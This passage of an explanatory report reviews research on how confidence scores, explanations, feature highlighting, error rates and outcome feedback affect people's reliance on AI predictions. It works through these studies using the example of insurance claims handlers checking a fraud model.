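That standard is hard to meet because the prediction alone often provides most of the gain. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students ten difficult visual puzzles each, chosen so that the AI was right on six. In each puzzle, students picked which of eight pictures completed a pattern. Students working alone solved 24.6%. Students who saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what appeared beside it, and no display did significantly better than the answer alone. With 20 students per display,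 the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from adding explanations or confidence scores.

With a bare label, a handler who wants to find the 20 errors has only the claim file to go on.

### A confidence score

A score can help the handler decide which claims to examine closely. Suppose the insurer has a score that separates the model's right and wrong predictions better than the one considered earlier. The model gives a high score to 60 claims and is right on 56 of them (93%). It gives a low score to the other 40 and is right on 24 (60%). The handler is right 70% of the time in both groups.

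| Who decides | 60 claims with a high score | 40 claims with a low score | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides all | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Handler decides all | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Model decides the high scores, handler the low | 56 | 28 | 84 |

The handler should follow the model on the first group and decide alone on the second, which gives 84. A novice should still follow every label and get 80.

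The gain again depends on the handler doing better than the model on cases where the model's confidence is low. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which this did not happen. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as the designers had hoped, but their decisions did not improve because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases.

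Even when a score is informative, people may not make full use of it. Students in the puzzle experiment who saw the AI's probability for each of the eight pictures solved 60.5% of the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a simple rule would have scored 69.5% by accepting the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next one and otherwise keeping the student's answer. They devised the rule after the experiment and applied it to existing answers, so a new trial might show a smaller gain. Still, an insurer that is legally allowed to automate some decisions should consider using the score to route claims instead of displaying it.

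#### When the score is wrong

A handler who knows their own accuracy is 70% should follow any label with a displayed score above 70%. If the software displays 75% for the second group instead of 60%, the handler follows every label and gets 80 claims right, 4 fewer than with accurate scores. If it displays 65% for the first group instead of 93%, the handler decides every claim alone and gets 70 right, 14 fewer than with accurate scores. Understating the model's accuracy does more harm here, although the understatement has to be larger than the overstatement to change the handler's decisions.

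Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested both overconfidence and underconfidence. They asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and confidence score. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but the groups saw different average confidence scores.

| Average displayed confidence | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
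|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit. Only about a quarter of the people given a misleading score noticed the problem.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on their practice answers. About three quarters now recognised a misleading score. But they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before, and the overall result did not improve significantly. An insurer that finds its scores are faulty should therefore correct them before displaying them, rather than display them with a warning.

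Language models may badly need this correction. Cohen and colleagues ran another experiment with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. People who saw its probabilities got 47.0% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answers.

Expressing doubt in words can also fail. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's reply, without making them more accurate. Explaining the doubt may also add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people reported an average confidence in their decisions of 5.78 out of 7 both with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty and with no explanation.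 They were more confident when the AI's stated certainty was high. Plain scores may help more. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

#### When a correct score is still hard to use

Most people assume that if they and the model both become more confident of fraud, then fraud is more likely. That can be false even when both sets of probabilities are calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, measure the largest violation of this assumption. Write *H* for the person's confidence in a positive answer, *A* for the AI's, and *Y* = 1 when the answer really is positive. The maximum alignment error is

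max over *h* ≤ *h*′ and *a* ≤ *a*′ of [ P(*Y* = 1 given *A* = *a*, *H* = *h*) − P(*Y* = 1 given *A* = *a*′, *H* = *h*′) ]

The alignment error is large for the earlier claims, where the handler's and the model's figures were each either 80% or 30%. When both figures were 30%, 15 of 40 claims (37.5%) were fraudulent. When the handler's figure was 80% and the model's was 30%, none were. The maximum alignment error is therefore 37.5 percentage points, and a handler who sensibly treats higher confidence as a sign of fraud will make mistakes.

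Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested whether this matters in a card game with 703 people. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random was red or black. The player then saw a perfectly calibrated AI probability and could change the guess. In one group, the researchers chose the 21 cards so that they tended to mislead the player in the same direction as the AI's probability. This group had an alignment error of 0.20, compared with 0.06 and 0.10 in two better-aligned groups. Among players who first guessed the less likely color, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often.

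One remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's own confidence. Among claims on which handlers were unsure, for instance, a displayed 80% should be right 80% of the time. In the card game, this adjustment cut the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but people made the better final guess only about 2 percentage points more often. To use it, the insurer would have to record handlers' confidence before showing them anything. The adjustment may also help over time, since *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment makes it possible to learn the best decision rule more efficiently.

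### An explanation

An explanation could help a handler notice that the model relied on something irrelevant, or save them the work of checking an answer. It could also just make the answer more convincing.

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation by revealing them in stages. Twenty-seven master's students answered up to 16 visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. The explanation was either a short text written by a language model or a heat map showing which parts of the image influenced the prediction. The students could change their answer at each stage, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

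| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's prediction, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations also didn't help students spot the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. The experiment is small, and no group had a third try without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from thinking about the puzzle again.

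A more persuasive explanation doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A quarter got no explanation of it, and the others read one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

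Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. Much of the increase came on cases where the AI was wrong, which cancelled the benefit of following it more often when it was right. The extremely persuasive text slowed people's decisions but did not increase reliance further, perhaps because they found it overdone. About 30% of people who saw no explanation or a neutral one scored higher than the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw the persuasive versions, though that difference could be due to chance.

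GPT-4o is well behind current models. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those from newer models and did not expect the newer explanations to change the pattern, but they did not test the newer explanations on people.

*The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a study where people labelled news articles with help from a language model. People's average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of 7 after they saw the model's label and explanation, and it rose whether or not the model's label matched the reference label. The share of people's labels that matched the reference rose from 68% to 76% when the model's label matched it, and fell from 26% to 18% when the model's label didn't.

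The evidence closest to the insurer's situation comes from an experiment with professional fraud analysts. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes the experiment, run with the fraud detection company Feedzai, in which the analysts reviewed real online purchases. They made no better decisions with any of three popular explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, than with the model's score alone.

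#### How people decide that the AI is wrong

The think-aloud study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, helps to explain these disappointments. Valerie Chen, Liao, Wortman Vaughan and Bansal asked 26 people to talk through their decisions as they judged either people's incomes or their professions. They identified three ways in which participants came to override the AI:

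- They had a strong view of the answer already. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- They disagreed with how the AI had used a feature, for example because it gave too much weight to age.
- They noticed a sign that this particular prediction was unreliable.

Explanations that scored or highlighted individual features interfered with the first of these. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less". In 31 instances, a participant had answered correctly without the AI and was then shown a wrong AI prediction with a feature explanation. They still gave the correct answer in only 13. Many of those who changed their minds said they had only a weak view and deferred to the AI.

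Feature explanations helped some people find errors in the second way, but the same reasoning also led a few participants to reject a correct prediction because they disagreed with the exact weight of one feature. A bar chart of weights encourages such disagreements, since almost nobody knows how much a person's age *should* count towards a prediction of income.

#### When an explanation does help

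The LSAT experiment is the main exception. Eighty students each answered ten questions, which the researchers had again chosen so that the AI was right on six.

| Shown beside the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
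| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

When students saw the model's explanation, they accepted more right answers, corrected more wrong ones, and scored above the AI's 60%. The experiment had no group working without the AI, so it can't establish complementary performance. Even with the best display, students left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem better than a visual one, but they changed the task, the model and the explanations together, so they can't isolate the reason. Another possible reason, based on Fok and Weld's argument about verification, is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to judge the answer, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. By that reasoning, "the repair invoice is dated before the storm" would be more useful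 to a claims handler than "the age of the policy counted most", because the handler can check the invoice.

### A selection of the case's features

Pointing the handler to the invoice is different from explaining the model. The software draws attention to part of the case, and the handler works out what that part means.

Chen and Talwalkar describe a test of this difference. Participants did a document-matching task modelled on assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made worse decisions than those who saw only the model's scores, though most believed the highlights were helpful. The researchers then designed highlights for this task, marking similar passages in the two documents. People who saw those made better decisions than either of the other groups.

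*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of how to choose what to highlight. An algorithm sees every feature of a case and reveals at most *k* of them. The person makes their best guess at the rest and then acts. They can still use their private information. The revealed facts are also true by construction, whereas a language model's summary might include something that isn't in the file.

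The best features to show depend on how the decider interprets the selection. A *sophisticated* decider knows the selection rule and draws conclusions from what the algorithm left out. A *naive* decider takes the features shown at face value and assumes nothing about the others.

Suppose a claim file contains answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about possible warning signs. The answers are independent of each other, and each is "yes" for 20% of claims. The screen has room for ten answers. The insurer could always show the same ten, or it could go down the list and show the first ten that are "yes", since "yes" is the surprising answer. The table uses Guo and Spiess's formulas, which are exact only for very long lists. The loss is the sum of the squared errors in the person's guesses about all 100 answers.

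| What the screen shows | Naive decider | Sophisticated decider |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten answers every time | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| The first ten surprising answers | 9.6 | 8.0 |

Both deciders do better with the surprises. The sophisticated decider gains more because they realise that any question the screen skipped before the tenth "yes" must have the answer "no". The naive decider still thinks each skipped question has a 20% chance of being a "yes".

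Relying on such inferences is risky. Suppose a file contains two independent numbers, the first 0 or 1 and the second 0 or 9, with every combination equally likely, and the screen can show only one of them. If it shows the first when their sum is odd and the second when it is even, a sophisticated decider can always work out both numbers and has no loss. A naive decider ignores what the choice of number reveals, and so guesses 4.5 for the second number when shown the first. The naive decider's squared loss averages 10.25 across all files, compared with 0.25 if the screen always showed the second number.

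Guo and Spiess prove that there is no upper limit on how much such clever rules can harm naive deciders. A rule designed for naive deciders can also fall arbitrarily far short of what a sophisticated decider could achieve. But finding the best rule for sophisticated deciders is NP-hard even when the screen shows only one feature, so nobody knows a fast method that works in general. For naive deciders, a computer can find the best rule by trying every small set of features. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive deciders.

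Showing a naive decider more information can also do harm. Suppose a claim is equally likely to have only the first of two warning signs, only the second, or neither. Someone who knows nothing else about the claim gives each sign a one-in-three chance. If the claim has neither sign and the screen shows that the first is absent, a naive decider raises their estimate for the second to one half, which is further from the truth.

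In a simulation with data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, Guo and Spiess found large gains from choosing which features to show for each home. They scaled the loss to equal 1 when the simulated decider saw nothing. Showing the same ten features of every home reduced the loss to 0.39. Choosing up to ten for each home reduced it to 0.16, which was better than showing all 43 features (0.24).

The algorithm in that last result chose the features by checking which ones brought the simulated decider's estimates closest to the truth, including the home's actual market value. An insurer can't do this for a new claim because it doesn't yet know whether the claim is fraudulent, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller. The simulation also had no human participants, and its deciders saw only the selected features. A handler who can open the whole file is less exposed to a bad selection,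 but may not look further.

### Error rates and past mistakes

The simplest information about errors is an overall accuracy rate, such as "right on 80 claims out of 100". This rate is the same for every claim, so it can't help anyone choose which labels to reject. People may also make little use of it, as in the age-guessing experiment.

An overall rate can mislead too. In the staged puzzle experiment, students read on screen that the AI had historically been about 76% accurate. Cohen and colleagues got this figure by combining two systems, one that was 87.9% accurate on a large test set and another that had solved 10 of 16 puzzles. The figure was too low for the first system and too high for the second.

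#### The model's accuracy in cases like this one

Chen and colleagues propose building *f* and *z* into the explanation. For fake hotel reviews, the screen might show that the model's predictions are right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word for the model. Calculating that figure requires the correct answers as well as *g*, so the bound on what a novice can learn from *g* alone doesn't apply to this display.

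Showing how often the model is right when it relies on a given feature can even help a novice beat the model. Suppose the model relies heavily on the age of the policy in 30 of the 100 claims and is right on only 12 of them. It is right on 68 of the other 70, for a total of 80. A novice who reads "right 40% of the time when it relies on policy age" should reverse those 30 labels. The novice would then be right on 18 of the 30 and 86 of the 100, without knowing anything about fraud.

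An engineer who saw the same figure could reverse the labels in the software, and then nobody would need the display. Accuracy rates below one half are therefore mostly useful for repairing the model. A rate of, say, 60% is more useful on the screen, because reversing the labels would make the predictions worse, but an experienced handler who is right 70% of the time should decide those claims without the model. The same reasoning applies to the confidence score, since a calibrated score is a kind of case-specific accuracy rate. Chen and colleagues' version has the advantage of including a reason, which the handler can compare with what they know.

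Estimating these rates reliably takes a lot of data. If the model was right on 12 of 30 past claims, its true accuracy on such claims could plausibly be from about 25% to 58%, so reversing the labels might be a mistake.

#### Tests of displays that include errors

More recent experiments on related ideas had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI*, people who saw a visual display of the AI's past performance still tended to follow it when it was wrong. The paper suggests that the display added complexity without making the model easier to understand. Before using a language model, people in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) studied written descriptions of the kinds of question it gets wrong. They became better at anticipating its failures in 10 subjects and worse in 4, possibly because some descriptions were harder to apply than others. Neither experiment tested Chen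 and colleagues' proposal to show an error rate for the feature at hand beside each prediction.

The most promising result comes from an older paper, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Its participants also made some decisions with two similar past cases on the screen. Each case included the AI's prediction and the correct answer, so the display contained examples of *f* and *z*.

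| Task | People alone | AI alone | AI with feature explanation | AI with two similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

When shown similar cases, people achieved complementary performance on both tasks. They couldn't have done this just by copying the correct answer from the most similar case, which would have given 60% to 63% accuracy.

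The published counts suggest that the display worked by showing participants when the AI had been wrong on similar cases. Participants saw a wrong prediction beside similar cases 78 times. In 23 of these instances, the AI had also been wrong on both similar cases, and participants answered correctly in 20. In the other 55, they answered correctly in only 14. Whenever the AI had been wrong on both similar cases in this experiment, its current prediction was also wrong.

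The model's errors on similar past cases wouldn't be a perfect warning elsewhere. Each task had only 16 cases, and the AI got six wrong, so the pattern depends on a handful of cases. The researchers also included more wrong predictions than the AI would normally make, which gave any warning sign more chances to be useful. An insurer could test the idea on its own records before building a screen. It would match each past claim that has an investigator's verdict with the two most similar earlier claims, then check how often the model's errors on the earlier claims coincide with an error on the later one.

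## Find out what people infer about errors when no one tells them the answer

A display can show a model's past mistakes only if somebody has looked up the correct answers. Often nobody has, or the answers come too late to help. A tenant who acts on a chatbot's advice about a deposit, for example, may never learn whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which includes an experiment without feedback, gives political questions as another example.

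People who aren't told the right answers still form a view of how good the model is. They notice how often it agrees with them, whether its mistakes look silly, and how well it does on cases that a person would find hard. Claims handlers will probably do this too if their insurer shows them the model's labels without saying which are correct.

### Agreement with one's own view

It can be quite reasonable to judge a model by how often it agrees with you. Let *h* be the share of claims that the handler gets right alone, *m* the share that the model gets right, and *A* the share on which they give the same answer. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

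*A* = *hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)

and solving for the model's accuracy gives

*m* = (*A* − (1 − *h*)) / (2*h* − 1)

The handler in the claims example is right on 70% of claims and agrees with the model on 62%. With the formula, the handler correctly calculates the model's accuracy as (0.62 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.80 without seeing any verdicts.

To do this, the handler has to know their own accuracy. From the same agreement rate, a handler who wrongly believes they are right 90% of the time would estimate the model's accuracy at 65%, and one who thinks they are always right would estimate 62%. Both would underrate a model that is more accurate than they are. A novice who guesses can't use the formula, because they agree with any model about half the time and the formula divides by zero. With only 100 claims, the estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 24 points either way, and the handler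 would need roughly 2,300 claims to reduce that to 5 points.

More claims don't help if the errors aren't independent. In every row of this table, the handler is right on 70 claims and the model on 80, and only the number of shared mistakes changes.

| Claims both get wrong | Claims only the handler gets right | Claims they agree on | Model accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 50% |
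| 2 | 18 | 54 | 60% |
| 6 | 14 | 62 | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | 70 | 100% |

If the handler and the model are both wrong on 10 claims instead of 6, they agree on 70, and the formula implies that the model makes no errors. If they are never wrong on the same claim, the formula implies that the model is no more accurate than a coin toss, even though the handler knows the answer to every claim the model gets wrong.

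*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether people judge a model by how much it agrees with them. In the first experiment, 301 online participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. They gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer. They never learned the correct answer.

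People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases and mostly agreed on the answers, although the majority was wrong on six. The model was right on 14 of the 20 in every group, but Lu and Yin arranged its predictions to match the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, depending on the group. All groups then saw the same predictions on ten cases that people found harder.

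On those ten cases, people who had seen more agreement relied on the model more, whether it was right or wrong. When their first answer differed from the model's, people in the high-agreement group switched to the model's answer more often than those in the low-agreement group, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought the model was more accurate and competent.

The design implies that this result is worse than it looks, because people relied least on the model that could have corrected the most of their mistakes. The model that always matched the majority made all six of the majority's mistakes. The model that matched the majority on only 40% of cases was right on all six, and made its own six mistakes on cases that most people got right.

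In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. Participants followed the model more when its accuracy was 80%, and the level of agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. The age-guessing experiment was less encouraging, but it compared seeing an accuracy rate with not seeing one, while Lu and Yin compared a high rate with a low one.

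When the stated accuracy was 80%, people who had often disagreed with the model relied on it slightly more than people who had usually agreed with it, though this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that the people who often disagreed had started to doubt themselves. You can also use the formula to estimate your own accuracy. If you know that a model is right 80% of the time and you agree with it on half the cases, your own accuracy should be about 50%.

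A third experiment kept the amount of agreement between people and the model roughly constant and varied how confident people were on those cases. Disagreement on cases where people felt confident reduced their reliance on the model, but only if they had also felt confident on the cases where they agreed with it. Lu and Yin think people treat a confident disagreement as an "obvious mistake" by the model. They worry that people who feel unsure of their own judgment may pay too little attention to disagreement. This evidence is weaker because Lu and Yin had to exclude about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

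A follow-up suggests that people do give less weight to agreement on hard cases. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. They built two real models with the same overall accuracy and switched between them so that each participant saw predictions that matched their own on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. Among the 493 people who passed the attention checks, the number of matches had little effect on how much they later relied on the predictions.

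Ignoring agreement was sensible here. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, and at that level agreement is almost no evidence of the model's accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues had also told everyone that the model was well calibrated, so participants needed other clues less. Even so, among participants who got no outcome feedback, those who had seen more agreement became more confident in their predictions.

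### What one answer suggests about the next

A handler who spots a mistake must also decide what it implies about other claims. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this step the human generalization function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′), the probability a person assigns to a model answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to question *x*′.

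To measure this, researchers asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed the model's answer to a different question and let people revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, arithmetic and tracking the positions of players in a soccer match.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs, so Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would. They collected 18,972 responses in total. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was correct was right 60% of the time.

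According to BERT's predictions, people revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). They also revise their expectations only for related subjects. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry changes what they expect on metabolism, but a correct answer about a television sitcom doesn't change what they expect on arithmetic.

These habits can make a better model do worse in practice. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a person who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may use it for all their calculus, including the single-variable problems it gets wrong, while they would use the first model only for arithmetic.

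Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well people's expectations matched the questions each model could answer. With right and wrong answers weighted equally, GPT-4 scored highest at 0.569 and Alpaca, a much smaller model, lowest at 0.466. They also scored the models using weights for someone who would use a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer. With those weights, Alpaca scored highest at 0.392 and GPT-4 lowest at 0.379. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

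The reversal appears in their table but is very small. With those weights, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and the figures imply that people would have given all eight models roughly a 60% chance of answering such questions correctly. It may be fairer to say that people were about equally bad at foreseeing the failures of strong and weak models. The beliefs in this calculation were also BERT's predictions of what people would think, not the views of people who had used these models.

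All eight models are now far behind the best, so the scores are of little use for predicting where a current model will surprise people. The way people generalise may outlast the particular failures, although Vafa and colleagues expect it to change as people get to know these systems.

### How hard the case looks to a human

People seem to expect AI to struggle with the same things they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They suppose people judge an AI as a teacher judges a pupil, on one scale of ability. People would then treat failing an easy question as strong evidence of low ability, and passing a hard one as strong evidence of high ability. This reasoning works for pupils because they mostly find the same questions hard.

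For an AI, the person has to guess how hard each question is. Dreyfuss and Raux write the perceived difficulty as

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection).

The researchers used 414 school mathematics problems and measured each problem's difficulty for humans by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Then 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving various problems, while another 222 estimated a randomly chosen person's chance.

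| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success of a random person | 85% | 30% |
| Expected success of ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | about 80% | about 80% |

Participants expected too much of ChatGPT on the easy problems and too little on the hard ones. Their estimates were much better predictions of other people's results than of ChatGPT's.

Next, participants saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their estimate for another. Their estimate rose about 13 points more after they saw it solve a very hard problem than after they saw it solve a very easy one. It fell about 5 points more after they saw ChatGPT fail a very easy problem than after they saw it fail a hard one. Neither difference was justified, because a problem's difficulty for humans was unrelated to ChatGPT's performance.

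Projection can persist despite a fair amount of evidence. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between giving a problem to a human or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. This policy is difficult to accept for someone who assumes a single scale of ability, on which whoever is better at hard problems should also be better at easy ones.

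When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of people ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem, and 55% found the best policy. When they presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% ended up choosing it for both, and 73% found the best policy. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 60 people, but they suggest that an insurer shouldn't give its fraud model a friendly name.

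#### Silly mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied reactions to blunders outside the laboratory, using a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real exchanges in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install the seat is as useless as one about brands of baby food, but a person might make the first mistake, and the second is much stranger.

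Parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake lowered their estimate of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than parents who saw the more reasonable kind. At the end, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Both groups judged the same chatbot, which gave useful answers most of the time, so the difference came from which errors they saw.

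A handler could easily react the same way. If the model flags a claim because it has confused two people with the same name, the handler may stop trusting it on claims where it does well. A model that makes only plausible mistakes would keep the handler's trust, even if it made more mistakes overall.

#### Expecting AI to be good at everything

Projection is only partial, as expectations of ChatGPT in the mathematics experiment fell about half as steeply with difficulty as expectations of a person did. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found a stronger contrast using trivia questions. Its 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system.

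A third of the participants got no feedback. They expected the AI to score 3.0 points more than they had, and another person to score only 0.8 points more. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for another person but hardly changed their estimate for the AI. Full projection does not easily explain this, though a participant's bad score may reflect gaps in their knowledge rather than how hard people in general find the questions.

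Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that models a score as depending on ability minus difficulty. The best-fitting model gave the AI a separate ability for each topic. But people expected those abilities to be much more closely related in an AI than in a person, so they expected an AI that was good at art history to be good at video games too. The actual relationships between topics were similar for people and AI. These participants had received feedback, so seeing actual scores had not removed the expectation.

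This expectation could hide an important weakness from an insurer. The model in an earlier example was right on 68 of 80 ordinary claims but only 12 of 20 water claims. A handler who assumes the model is equally accurate on all claims will see how well it does on fires and thefts and trust it on water claims too.

### Errors on easy tasks and on hard ones

If failures on easy tasks damage trust more than failures on hard ones, they should also make people less willing to use a tool. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 adults in the United States. Participants watched an AI tool try to produce ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

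Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them. They had to write their own instructions and didn't find out how they had done until the end.

| Errors seen | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | $0.27 |
| 3 of 10 | $0.24 |
| 5 of 10 | $0.21 |

As expected, people bid less after seeing more errors. Going from one error to five lowered bids by only 6 cents, though the expected reward would have fallen by 20 cents if the error rate had carried over to the new diagrams. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams mattered even less. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

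This contradicts Dreyfuss and Raux less than it seems to. They found that an easy failure lowered people's estimate of success by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. With a reward of 50 cents, that is worth 2.5 cents, half the roughly 5-cent difference that Anthis and colleagues had planned their experiment to detect. On a survey measure of how useful people expected AI to be, easy failures did lower ratings slightly more than hard ones.

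Participants also saw a summary of the tool's error rate before they bid. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, the effect of agreement disappeared after people saw a similar figure, so the summary may have made the type of error matter less here too.

People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI may be an exception. After seeing five failures on easy diagrams, they bid about 9 cents less than people who follow AI closely. Anthis and colleagues found this by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs a new test. A possible explanation is that people who follow AI closely already knew it can fail at simple things.

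People may not mind a strange pattern of errors if they can see what the pattern is. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. In this experiment, a pattern of failing on simple cases was as easy to notice as a pattern of failing on complex ones. A fraud model's errors are unlikely to follow such an obvious pattern.

### When the inference works

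A handler who is reliable on at least some claims can learn something from agreement or from apparent blunders. Suppose the handler feels sure about 40 of the 100 claims and is right on 38 of them, while the model is right on 36 of the same 40, and their errors are independent. They will agree on about 86% of these claims, and the formula will correctly put the model's accuracy on them at 90%.

On the other 60 claims, the handler is right on 32 and the model on 44, or 73%. Agreement is nearly useless for judging the model's accuracy here, because even a flawless model would agree with the handler only about two percentage points more often. The handler will be tempted to apply the 90% from the easy claims to these hard ones, where that figure is much too high and they most need the model. Lu and Yin warn against generalising like this.

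Agreement with the model is also weak evidence of its accuracy if the handler shares its mistakes. Suppose the insurer trained the model on old claims that handlers had labelled and investigators had never checked. If those handlers wrongly believed that round sums point to fraud, the model will have learned to flag round sums, and a handler with the same belief will think it is very accurate. Being confident doesn't prevent this, since most people were confident and wrong on six of Lu and Yin's 20 cases. Agreement is better evidence when the handler's view rests on information the model didn't have, such as what a claimant said on the phone.

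Even then, the handler needs to know how often they are right when they feel sure. Lu and Yin suggest having people decide past cases and then telling them how they did. An insurer with enough verdicts to do that could run the model on the same claims and measure its accuracy directly.

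## Give feedback from which errors can be learned

The insurer can also show handlers the investigators' verdict on each claim. This outcome feedback lets handlers get past the limit that Chen and colleagues described, because they can see *f* for that claim from the verdict and *z* by comparing the verdict with the label.

After 100 claims, the handler has seen 20 errors and 80 correct labels, and can look for something the 20 errors have in common.

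Even a novice can learn from feedback where a model makes errors. In the earlier example, the model was usually wrong when it relied on the age of the policy, and the novice had to read that error rate on the screen. Novices can work out the rate themselves if the screen names the feature the model relied on for each claim and the verdicts arrive afterwards. They can group the claims by feature and use the verdicts to see which group contains the errors.

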